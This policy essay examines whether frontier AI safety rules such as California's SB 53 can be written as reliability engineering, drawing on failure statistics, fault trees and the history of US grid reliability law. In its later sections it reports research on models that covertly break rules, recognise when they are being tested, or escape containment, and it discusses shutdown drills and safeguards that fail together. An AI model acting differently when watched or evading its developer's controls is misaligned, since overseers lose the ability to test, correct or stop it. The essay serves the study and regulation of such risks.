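# Framing Frontier AI Safety Requirements as Ordinary Reliability Engineering

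## What is being reframed, and why

Frontier AI safety requirements are rules for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, known as frontier models. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the computation used to train them or by the developer's revenue. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a database copy of the enacted text). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

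The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

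Some advocates of frontier AI safety requirements would justify them as infrastructure reliability, consumer protection or cybersecurity measures. Legislators already know these fields, and the advocates hope that people who doubt warnings of catastrophe will accept the rules anyway. Judging this strategy requires separating the requirement (what a rule obliges a developer to do) from its justification.

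### The usual requirements

Six requirements recur in frontier proposals:

- A published safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks.
- Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by making a weapon or breaking into computer systems.
- An outside audit puts the developer's tests and safeguards in front of people who do not work for it.
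- Incident reports tell a public authority about serious failures within a fixed time.
- Security for model weights keeps thieves and insiders from copying or altering the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.
- The power to stop a release lets a government body keep an unsafe model off the market.

SB 53 covers these unevenly. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For capability thresholds, outside assessment and weight security, the framework only has to describe the developer's approach to each. The state sets no standards of its own for these, and no state body can stop a release.

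Other states have followed a similar pattern. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Proposals to let government block a model have so far been federal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted that power along with a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Mandatory audits and blocking powers therefore still need the most additional political support, and a new frame would have to be most persuasive on them.

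### New words, a new legal model, or a different rule

The standard definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In the passage that *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces, framing means selecting some aspects of a situation and making them "more salient" in a text to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy.

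Drafters should pay attention to the remedy each frame suggests. Suppose a model gets out of its test environment. An advocate who calls this a reliability failure will say that the system departed from its specification, blame the engineering and ask for better monitoring. An advocate who calls it a loss of control may blame the decision to build such a system and ask for a halt. Both descriptions are accurate, but they make different remedies easier to propose, so a change of frame tends to influence the rule even when nobody intends it to.

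The term "reframing" is used for three different changes. In one, only the justification, title or vocabulary changes, and the developer's obligations stay the same. A good check is to delete the justifications from both versions and see whether a compliance officer would do the same things on the same dates under each.

Another change keeps the obligation but moves it into a different legal model, an existing kind of regulation with its own regulator, triggers and remedies. SB 53 contains a small example. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer may then meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with the federal rules instead. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Reports then need not go to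 California, though the substance of the duty stays the same.

The remaining possibility is that the rule itself changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis written days before the bill's final passage, lists amendments that show how easily a changed rule can be mistaken for new wording. One renamed "safety and security protocols" as "frontier AI frameworks", which sounds like a change of vocabulary, but it also confined the duty to large developers. Others dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The committee attributes the narrowing to opponents' concerns, so the amendments are not evidence that softer language weakens rules. They do show that a drafter cannot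 tell from a new label whether the obligation has changed.

### The case for reframing

The idea predates the current laws. *Reframing the AI Risk*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, proposed presenting AI models as software products whose integrity needs checking, because arguments about superintelligent machines were not "respectable" with the public or engineers. It argued that most people would agree it is madness to run critical infrastructure on a program nobody has audited or can fix. The post presented this framing as a first stage, with harder cases to follow once people accepted the language.

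In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) argues instead that AI safety is already mostly a branch of safety engineering, and that the focus on human extinction has obscured this. She is not proposing engineering language as a way to advance some other concern. She thinks the narrow focus on extinction sidelines engineers who are fixing today's systems, suggests to the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and makes practical lawmakers wary of what sounds like science fiction.

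Kasirzadeh's evidence is a literature review. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the research databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential works. They screened the resulting 2,783 candidates down to 383 and sorted these into eight groups by the type of risk each addressed. The largest group, noise and outliers, covers systems that fail on messy or unusual data. The smallest, undesirable behaviour, includes the few papers that treat existential risk directly. By her count, roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete way of reducing some risk.

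The review supports well the modest conclusion that a great deal of research its authors regard as AI safety has nothing to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence of what the field worries about. The search closed on 1 November 2023, before any of the state frontier laws existed, and it left out most preprints and all of the online forums where, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, much of the discussion takes place. "Robust" is also a common word in machine learning for ordinary statistical quality, which probably helps to explain why noise and outliers ranked highest. The groups overlap with catastrophic concerns, since work on AI systems whose goals diverge from human preferences falls under "lack of control enforcement". The review did not test how voters or legislators respond to any framing, and its abstract describes the effects of the extinction framing on them as "potential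 drawbacks".

Kasirzadeh lists five advantages for governance if lawmakers treat AI safety as part of systems engineering:

1. Legislation can target specific, observable failures, and lawmakers need not decide whether superintelligence is plausible.
2. Coalitions become easier to build, because experts in software security, ethics, human–computer interaction and safety engineering see their own expertise recognised.
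3. Oversight can be more agile, using tools like those of medical-device law that fit the way developers deploy and update AI.
4. Firms have less room for "compliance theatre", since they must meet measurable standards instead of drafting speculative pledges.
5. People who will never agree on the probability of extinction can still support rules that keep self-driving cars from speeding and make financial models hard to manipulate.

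The coalition argument is a political prediction that later evidence can test. The first and fourth advantages depend on the harm being observable. This works well for a vehicle that speeds, but less well for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because a regulator wants to act before there is any failure to observe. Capability tests partly solve this problem by providing a measurement in advance. Both examples under the fifth advantage are products in a particular sector, but a frontier model is not confined to one sector.

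Her own proposals have the same tilt. She would mandate robustness testing, disclosure documents and data governance for AI in safety-critical or rights-critical settings, create a confidential database of near misses modelled on aviation's, fund expert bodies to audit models, and invest in open-source oversight tools. These proposals cover incident reporting and outside audits but not weight security or the power to stop a release, although one of the regimes she recommends borrowing from, the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, does work by withholding approval. On incidents, the engineering frame is broader than California's SB 53. The law counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, while in aviation terms a theft that hurt nobody would be a clear near miss.

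Kasirzadeh answers the objection that present-day fixes cannot scale to a superintelligent system by arguing that safety engineering has always been incremental. Early aircraft inspections, for example, grew into today's airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. The disagreement is mainly about this reply, because learning from failures requires failures that people survive and can study, and those who fear loss of control doubt that the worst AI failure would be one of them. Kasirzadeh also assumes that AI will reshape infrastructure, labour markets and public debate long before it endangers humanity. If the danger arrived sooner, incremental safety work would have less time to succeed.

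The other objection is that extinction narratives usefully focus attention and funding. She agrees that focus has value but argues that it becomes counterproductive once it crowds out other research or erodes public trust, and she adds that visible short-term benefits could legitimise long-term work. There is some indirect evidence on crowding out. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites experiments in which Hoes and Gilardi exposed some of 10,800 American and British participants to existential-risk narratives. Those participants became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. So the public does not seem to trade one worry for the other, but the experiments did not address whether research funders or legislators do. The post still favours leading with concrete harms, on the view that they move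 people to act.

### AI as a normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more radical version of the argument in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI a "normal technology" because, they argue, it is like electricity and the internet in being transformative but slow to spread through society and open to human control. They intend the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription, so anyone who adopts it is accepting a forecast as well as choosing a wording.

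The forecast changes which rules make sense. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They would place the main defences against misuse downstream of the model. They trust email filters and browser protections more than limits on the model, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud. They support transparency duties, adverse-event reports, early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, all of which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build or distribute powerful models and bans on models whose weights anyone can download. They would probably also oppose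 a general power to stop releases.

Their essay also gives a reason for reframing that is not mainly tactical. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars who fought California's 2024 frontier bill, SB 1047, objected because its justifications made sense only to people who already shared its premises. On this view, a rule based on harms that nearly everyone recognises is more legitimate as well as easier to pass. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not think common ground extends to every rule. Concentrating control over AI might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the risks they care about, while spreading access would do the reverse, and rewording a rule cannot resolve that conflict.

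The position has since moved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast the effects arrive. They want a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment but makes resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb shocks, central. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor held that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impacts. Now the group plans to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research itself, to get early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, which suggests that agents cannot yet do open-ended research. A drafter who cites "normal technology" to argue that frontier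 models deserve no special scrutiny would be relying on a reading that its proponents no longer support and may never have supported.

### Three claims to test

The opposing worry is that reframing a requirement around outages and fraud will leave out the cases that motivated it, such as a model that evades its developer's control. Nate Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, grants that the issues overlap but argues that the remedies for deepfakes, or even for AI-assisted bioterrorism, are quite different from those that superintelligence requires.

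Advocates of reframing often make three claims at once, and each needs different evidence. The first is that the new wording wins more public support, which researchers can test by showing different wordings to different people and comparing the responses. The second is that it wins more votes in legislatures, which only legislators' behaviour can show, because a popular bill can still die in committee. The third is that the enacted rule still covers catastrophe, which can be checked only by reading the final text and asking whether a model that helped to make a weapon, or escaped its developer's control, would still trigger a duty.

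## Writing a safety requirement in reliability terms

A frontier AI rule framed as reliability engineering has to use the field's definitions as well as its vocabulary. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does what its specification requires, for a stated time and under stated conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim about AI needs a definition of failure, a description of the users, inputs, tools and hostile conditions the system must handle, and evidence that still applies to the system in use. A bill that required frontier models to be "reliable" without specifying these would give a compliance officer nothing to check.

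### Failure rates, service targets and error budgets

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a measure of exposure, such as hours, miles or requests. The right measure depends on the harm. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends a rate of failures over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when needed, it recommends the probability of failure on demand. Availability, the share of time a service works, suits an airline booking system, where the loss grows with the length of the outage.

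Online services mostly measure reliability by availability. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, describes the method. The product's managers set a service target, and a monitoring system measures performance against it. The error budget is one minus the target, and according to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a team may use it for anything it likes, including risky launches. A service with a 99.99% target and 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 requests a day. Releases continue until failures use up the budget, then stop while engineers work on stability. Google does not want its teams to beat the target by much, because extra reliability costs money and slows new features.

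A 99.9% availability target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month (0.1% of 43,200 minutes), the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. This is a sensible allowance for outages because users can wait or try again, and the company can compensate them. Using this calculation means assuming that failures are alike and that later good service makes up for earlier bad service. Neither assumption holds for irreversible harm, so legislators would not accept a similar allowance for a model helping people build weapons.

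Service engineers recognise the limit. In Google's example of an app that stores contacts, missing profile pictures call for a quick repair, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, it is appropriate to take the whole service down. Advocates of availability targets, writing in Communications of the ACM, argue that users cannot notice the difference between 99.99% and 100% availability, but name antilock brakes and pacemakers as exceptions.

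The automatic halt is the part of the error budget worth copying into a frontier rule, because both sides agree to it before anyone knows whose launch it will delay. Google says the system works only if the reliability staff have the authority to stop launches.

### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that neither reliability nor safety implies the other. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss, whether or not the system met its specification.

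Her best-known case is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, which was expected. The onboard software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early, so the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both worked, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact.

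A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. A chemical plant can meet its production schedule for years while leaking toxins. An operator who ignores a written procedure because following it would be dangerous is unreliable but safe. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but each burst does more damage because the pressure inside is higher. Leveson concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

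An AI model that gives accurate, consistent help to everyone is reliable, even when it tells someone how to make a pathogen. A model that refuses half of all harmless chemistry questions is unreliable but may be safer.

A drafter can bring safety under reliability by writing it into the specification. If a plant's specification forbids leaks, a leak is a failure and reliability covers it. Pan and colleagues do this by counting unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools as failures. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the question to a person. This works for any hazard the drafter can name. However, Leveson argues in a column for Communications of the ACM that almost all the software accidents she has studied came from flawed requirements, and that testing only compares software with its requirements. A test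 cannot reveal a hazard that the requirements left out. For a frontier rule, the list of outcomes that count as failure therefore matters more than any percentage attached to it.

Research on AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, shows what reliability measures can and cannot capture. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, changed data formats, and compared each model's stated confidence with its results. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over that period. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on general assistant tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. A reliability law could push developers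 to fix these defects.

Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score, reasoning that an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their safety measure was also narrow. It covered violations such as unauthorised changes to bookings, most commonly wrong charges or refunds, and left out deliberate attacks and whether a model's values match people's. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. A law built on their metrics would improve customer service agents without addressing catastrophic risk, unless it added other kinds of requirements.

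### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

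A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total.

The rule also limits what the agent results can show. The customer service test used 26 tasks with five runs each. Zero violations in all 130 runs would have shown only that a model's violation rate was below about 2.3%. The real bound is weaker because repeated runs of one task are not fully independent.

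Two papers from 1993 worked out what this means for software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a typical aircraft requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the long wait. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model to data from a real program and estimated that the last bug engineers had to remove would take 340,000 years to appear.

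Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by another route. They concluded that an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run failure-free for some period should believe it has an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. For even odds of a billion trouble-free hours, the observer must therefore first watch a billion such hours or have strong evidence from elsewhere. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

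Language models are easier to test than flight controls, and an automated system can send one 3 million prompts. Butler and Finelli themselves allow that very low failure rates are measurable where a system handles few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real use. For a frontier model the harder problem is satisfying the assumptions behind the formula:

- The trials must resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that reliability belongs to a program in a particular environment, and that engineers had no method of carrying a result from one environment to another.
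- The trials must be independent. Three million rewordings of 100 questions may be worth little more than 100 trials.
- Someone must be able to recognise a failure. Checking a refund is easy, but checking whether a set of laboratory instructions would work takes an expert and possibly a laboratory.
- The system must stay the same. Pan and colleagues say that evidence may expire when the developer changes the model, its tools or the documents it draws on.

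A developer may also point to its track record. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that it will succeed next time as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company that has released ten models without a disaster could therefore claim 11/12, or about 92%, for the next one. They consider this optimistic because it assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones. That assumption fits frontier models poorly, since each new one is supposed to do things its predecessors could not.

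### Safeguards that fail together

When one safeguard is not good enough, engineers add another, which is called redundancy. They usually work out what it achieves with a fault tree, starting with an unwanted event and working backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The probabilities roughly add if any one failure would be enough to cause the event, and multiply if several failures must happen together and are independent.

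Suppose the unwanted event is a model giving a user a working recipe for a weapon. The model is trained to refuse such requests, and a separate filter scans its output. Each safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on the same attempt once in a million attempts.

Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause, such as both handling requests in a rare language badly. The shared cause defeats both safeguards in 0.1 × 1/1,000 of attempts, or once in 10,000. The remaining independent failures coincide in fewer than one in a million attempts. The pair therefore fails about a hundred times more often than if all their failures were independent. Halving each safeguard's independent failures would barely change the total, so the money should go on removing the shared cause.

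A tenth is illustrative, but dependence between safeguards is a well-documented problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

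Ordinary testing tends to miss this. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took that as proof that the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 in 100 million per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

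Pan and colleagues report that AI agents built on the same model also tend to fail together. A developer that uses one copy of a model to monitor another therefore gets less protection than it would if the copies failed independently. Attackers reduce that protection further because they search for a single request that defeats every layer at once.

Leveson is more sceptical of fault trees than most engineers. She thinks they are inadequate for safety if they consider only component failures, since the Mars lander was lost without any. She also writes that in virtually every accident she has examined, a probabilistic assessment had ruled the accident out. Her sample consists of accidents, so it cannot show how often such assessments were right, but her observation is still a good reason to keep the calculated probability out of the law. A rule can require a developer to draw the tree and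 justify each claim that two safeguards are independent, without treating the probability at the top as proof of safety.

### Translating the usual requirements

The table puts the usual frontier requirements into reliability terms. It adds staged release, shutdown drills and change control, which reliability engineers already practise.

| Requirement | Wording in reliability terms | Fit |
|---|---|---|
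| Incident reports | Report each listed type of failure, with the amount of use over which it occurred | Good |
| Staged release | Start with a small share of users and expand while measured failures stay under a limit | Good if the developer can withdraw the model |
| Shutdown drills | Show at set intervals that staff can stop the system within a set time | Good for accidents |
| Change control | Retest whatever a change affects before putting it into service | Good |
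| Safety framework | Publish the failure definitions, operating conditions, evidence and expiry dates | Good for named hazards |
| Outside audit | Have an independent body check performance against the specification | Good for named hazards |
| Weight security | Limit the rate of unauthorised access | Partial |
| Power to stop a release | Require the system to pass a qualification test before it enters service | Partial |
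| Capability thresholds | No natural equivalent | Poor |
| Decision not to build | No equivalent | None |
| Protection against loss of control | Treat any departure from permitted actions as a failure | Poor |

Incident reporting fits best because reliability engineers already record failures, find their causes, fix them and check that the fixes worked. Pan and colleagues add that a count of incidents is not a rate unless the report also gives the amount of use, a condition drafters often miss. They studied 479 cases in which self-driving cars from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox dropped out of autonomous mode on California roads between 2017 and 2019. The companies rank differently by raw count than by events per mile. After accounting for mileage, Cruise and Pony AI improved over the period, while Waymo and Zoox showed no clear trend. A rule for frontier AI could require incident reports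 to include task-hours or the number of actions an agent took.

The rule should also require reports to list every contributing condition, with a corrective action for each. Before a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people, earlier incidents had prompted a fix for the flight-control computers of that type of aircraft. Leveson explains that the fix was recommended but not mandatory because nobody had labelled the computer problem a "cause" of those incidents, and the airline put it off. Reporting this way would make such delays less likely.

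Staged release borrows from canarying, the engineering practice of giving a new version a small part of the normal workload first. It catches common problems easily, but by the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 sessions without a failure rule out only failures more frequent than about 3 in 10,000. Staged release also depends on being able to reverse it, and a developer cannot take back published model weights.

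Shutdown drills measure the probability of failure on demand, and 300 drills without a failure would show that it is below about 1 in 100. Pan and colleagues would also measure how long it takes to detect and contain a problem, and what share of unsafe actions the controls intercept before they have any outside effect. They want the control to sit outside the agent, where the agent cannot disable or change it. Drills show that the shutdown switch works when nothing is resisting it, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

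A change-control requirement written in reliability terms could be stricter than a rule that applies only when a developer releases a new model. Pan and colleagues want developers to document any change to a prompt, policy, tool or workflow and to retest the affected parts. An agent that gains access to a company's payment system would need new evidence even if the underlying model stays the same. They would also treat every change that a self-modifying system keeps as a new version to qualify.

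A safety framework resembles a reliability case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system will perform as claimed. Auditors can check such a document against the system, as they do in other industries. The document and the audit cover only the failures the document lists, so a framework that covers outages and wrong answers could pass every audit without addressing weapons.

Reliability terms only partly fit weight security, because theft is deliberate. Failure rates describe events that recur for the same reasons, but thieves study the defences and return with better methods. A year without a theft does not bound next year's risk if the model has become more valuable. Pan and colleagues include hostile conditions among those a system must withstand, so reliability tests can cover known attacks. Cybersecurity rules, which like grid reliability law are a possible legal model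 for a frontier bill, deal with intruders more directly.

The power to stop a release has two counterparts in engineering. Teams with an error budget stop releases only after failures have used it up. Aviation is a closer match, because an aircraft system must meet its certification requirements before it enters service. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they fully deploy an agent. A government could also require a test before release, but the result would have to justify refusing permission. For catastrophic risk, that test usually measures a dangerous capability.

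### Where the translation breaks down

Capability thresholds do not work as reliability requirements and need their own wording. A threshold commits a developer to extra safeguards once a model can, for example, give expert-level help with a biological weapon. A model that gives such help accurately every time is highly reliable at that task, and greater reliability makes it more dangerous. Counting every dangerous answer as a failure would not solve this, because it would measure how often the safeguards let one through, while the threshold concerns what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards or stole the weights.

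A decision not to build a system cannot be expressed in reliability terms, because reliability is measured against a purpose that the method takes as given. Leveson includes the option of not building in safety engineering, writing that not building a nuclear bomb is "the surest protection against accidental detonation." A bill justified entirely by reliability would have difficulty supporting a refusal to let a developer train a model, however dangerous, because the remedy for a bad system in reliability engineering is a better system.

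Loss of control is the hardest case to write in reliability terms, though part of it does translate. Pan and colleagues treat it as a reliability failure when an agent in a security test gets past its containment and reaches real systems, because the test has departed from its specified conditions. Ordinary controls such as isolated test environments, lists of permitted targets and shutdown switches reduce that risk. The statistical evidence does not carry over, because nobody has a record of catastrophic losses of control from which to estimate a rate. Near misses help, but nobody knows how often they would lead to a catastrophe.

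Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would violate the 3/*n* rule's assumption that test trials and real use come from the same population. If a model misbehaves only when it judges that nobody is testing it, 3 million clean trials don't show how it behaves in use.

There is evidence that models can tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into the two categories. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published the same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate at which it did so in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. After training,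 the model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so the researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement, which a reliability report would record only as a lower failure rate.

Drafters can reduce the problem by requiring monitoring of real use alongside tests, and by asking developers to disclose how often a model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Neither measure produces a failure rate for loss of control. A bill that uses reliability language for incident reports, staged release, drills and change control would therefore still need separate clauses, written without that language, for capability thresholds, theft of model weights and loss of control.

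## Choosing a legal model: grid reliability, product safety or cybersecurity

After wording the duties, a drafter must decide who will enforce them, what triggers enforcement, what the enforcer must prove and what happens to a developer that fails to comply. Copying an existing body of law is appealing largely because it settles all these questions at once. The obvious candidates are the rules for the electricity grid, the law on unsafe products and misleading sellers, and cybersecurity law.

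### Grid reliability

North American utilities followed voluntary reliability rules for almost forty years. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces the system to a council that the industry formed in 1968, after a blackout across the Northeast. Members complied with its criteria out of peer pressure and self-interest. By 1997 electricity markets were opening to competition, and both the council's own panel and a Department of Energy task force concluded that the rules had to become mandatory. The council, which later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), wrote the legislation with utilities, generators and large consumers. Its board approved the agreed text in February 1999.

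Supporters described the plan in modest terms. Senator Frank Murkowski, in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Electricity legislation goes to US House*, called it an "industry run organization" that would set "rules of the road". NERC's general counsel, Cook (2001), in *Prepared Testimony of David N. Cook*, told senators that the country needed the change to get the benefits of competitive electricity markets. The Senate passed a stand-alone bill by unanimous consent, as the Congressional Record for 30 June 2000 shows, but it did not become law.

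In August 2003 a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada, at a cost of about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's voluntary standards and that the violations had contributed directly to the blackout. Congress still took two more years to legislate. In November 2003 a broad energy bill that included the reliability text fell two votes short of overcoming a Senate filibuster. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better Prospects for Energy Bill in the Senate*, the main dispute was over legal protection for the makers of a fuel additive, an issue unrelated to the grid. Cantwell (2004), in *Stand-Alone Reliability*, complained to the Senate that the larger bill was holding the reliability rules hostage, and asked how weakening the Safe Drinking Water Act would help keep the lights on.

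Congress passed the energy bill in July 2005, by 275–156 in the House and 74–26 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Utility Provisions in House-Passed H.R. 6, 109th Congress*. First and Faugust write that the bill included the agreed text "almost verbatim".

This history offers advocates of reframing only limited encouragement. The reliability rules had an ordinary justification, an industry draft and a unanimous Senate vote, yet they became law only after more than six years and a disaster, as part of a larger bill. The framing may have helped keep opponents from rewriting the text while it waited, but it did not get the bill onto the calendar.

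#### How industry standards became federal law

The statute, section 824o of title 16 of the U.S. Code, divides the work between NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the government's energy regulator:

1. Industry experts draft a standard through NERC, and stakeholders comment and vote on it.
2. NERC files the standard with FERC, which may approve it if it is reasonable, does not unduly favour anyone and serves the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition.
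3. If FERC disapproves, it must send the standard back, because it has no power to write the text itself.
4. FERC can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem.
5. NERC and its regional bodies audit companies and fine violators, subject to FERC's review. FERC can also fine a company directly.

Any user, owner or operator of the high-voltage system can be liable for breaching a standard, even if no outage occurs. The evidence comes from audits, spot checks and companies' reports on themselves. In 2025 FERC could impose fines of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day. The law also allows sanctions that limit a company's activities or operations. The utility Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout in Florida.

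The arrangement started slowly. NERC initially submitted 107 standards, and FERC approved 83 of them and asked for more information on the rest. It ordered changes to 56 of the 83, in more than 330 instructions. Three years later, NERC had responded to about 15% of those instructions. It had estimated that most standards would take a year, but the average was 21.7 months. After industry voters in one project used the ballot to delay a change FERC had ordered, FERC told NERC in 2010 to amend its procedures so that a vote could not block an order.

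Results have been good on the hazards that the standards specifically address. Trees touching power lines helped cause the 2003 blackout, but no tree contact has caused a cascading outage in the two decades since the law passed. First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC with no obvious reason to undersell the system, leave open whether this is due to the standards or to luck.

#### What a frontier rule would gain and lose

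The main advantage of the grid reliability approach is that duties would not depend on a sale or an injury. A company that operates a frontier model would fall under the standards even if the model had no customers, just as a company that operates a transmission line does. Technical details could also change without a new act of Congress.

Coverage could be more flexible too. NERC's registration rules use size thresholds, but a further clause covers any entity reasonably judged material to the system. Many wind and solar plants below the thresholds had tripped offline together after a single fault, so in 2022 FERC told NERC to register plants whose combined effect was material. California's SB 53 identifies frontier models by training compute and has no such clause. Adding one could let a regulator cover a model that used less compute than the threshold but turned out to be dangerous.

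The grid reliability statute does not authorise NERC or FERC to set or enforce standards for the "adequacy or safety" of electric facilities. It defines reliable operation as avoiding instability, uncontrolled separation and cascading failures. The law therefore separates reliability from safety, as engineers do. If a drafter copied the section and replaced "the bulk-power system" with "AI models", the new law would not authorise its regulator to set safety standards.

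AI developers also have less shared interest in strict rules than utilities do. Utilities run a connected grid on which one careless company can black out the others, so each has a reason to want strict rules for the rest. AI developers compete, and one developer's lapse does not stop another's model from working. The grid has between 1,200 and 1,800 registered entities, depending on the year, and they disagree enough to check one another. A ballot among a handful of frontier developers would come closer to letting the regulated companies write their own rules. FERC warned NERC at the start against standards that reflected the "lowest common denominator" of industry practice, and it could enforce the warning because it had engineers and a record of earlier blackouts. A new AI regulator would have fewer engineers and a shorter record of past failures.

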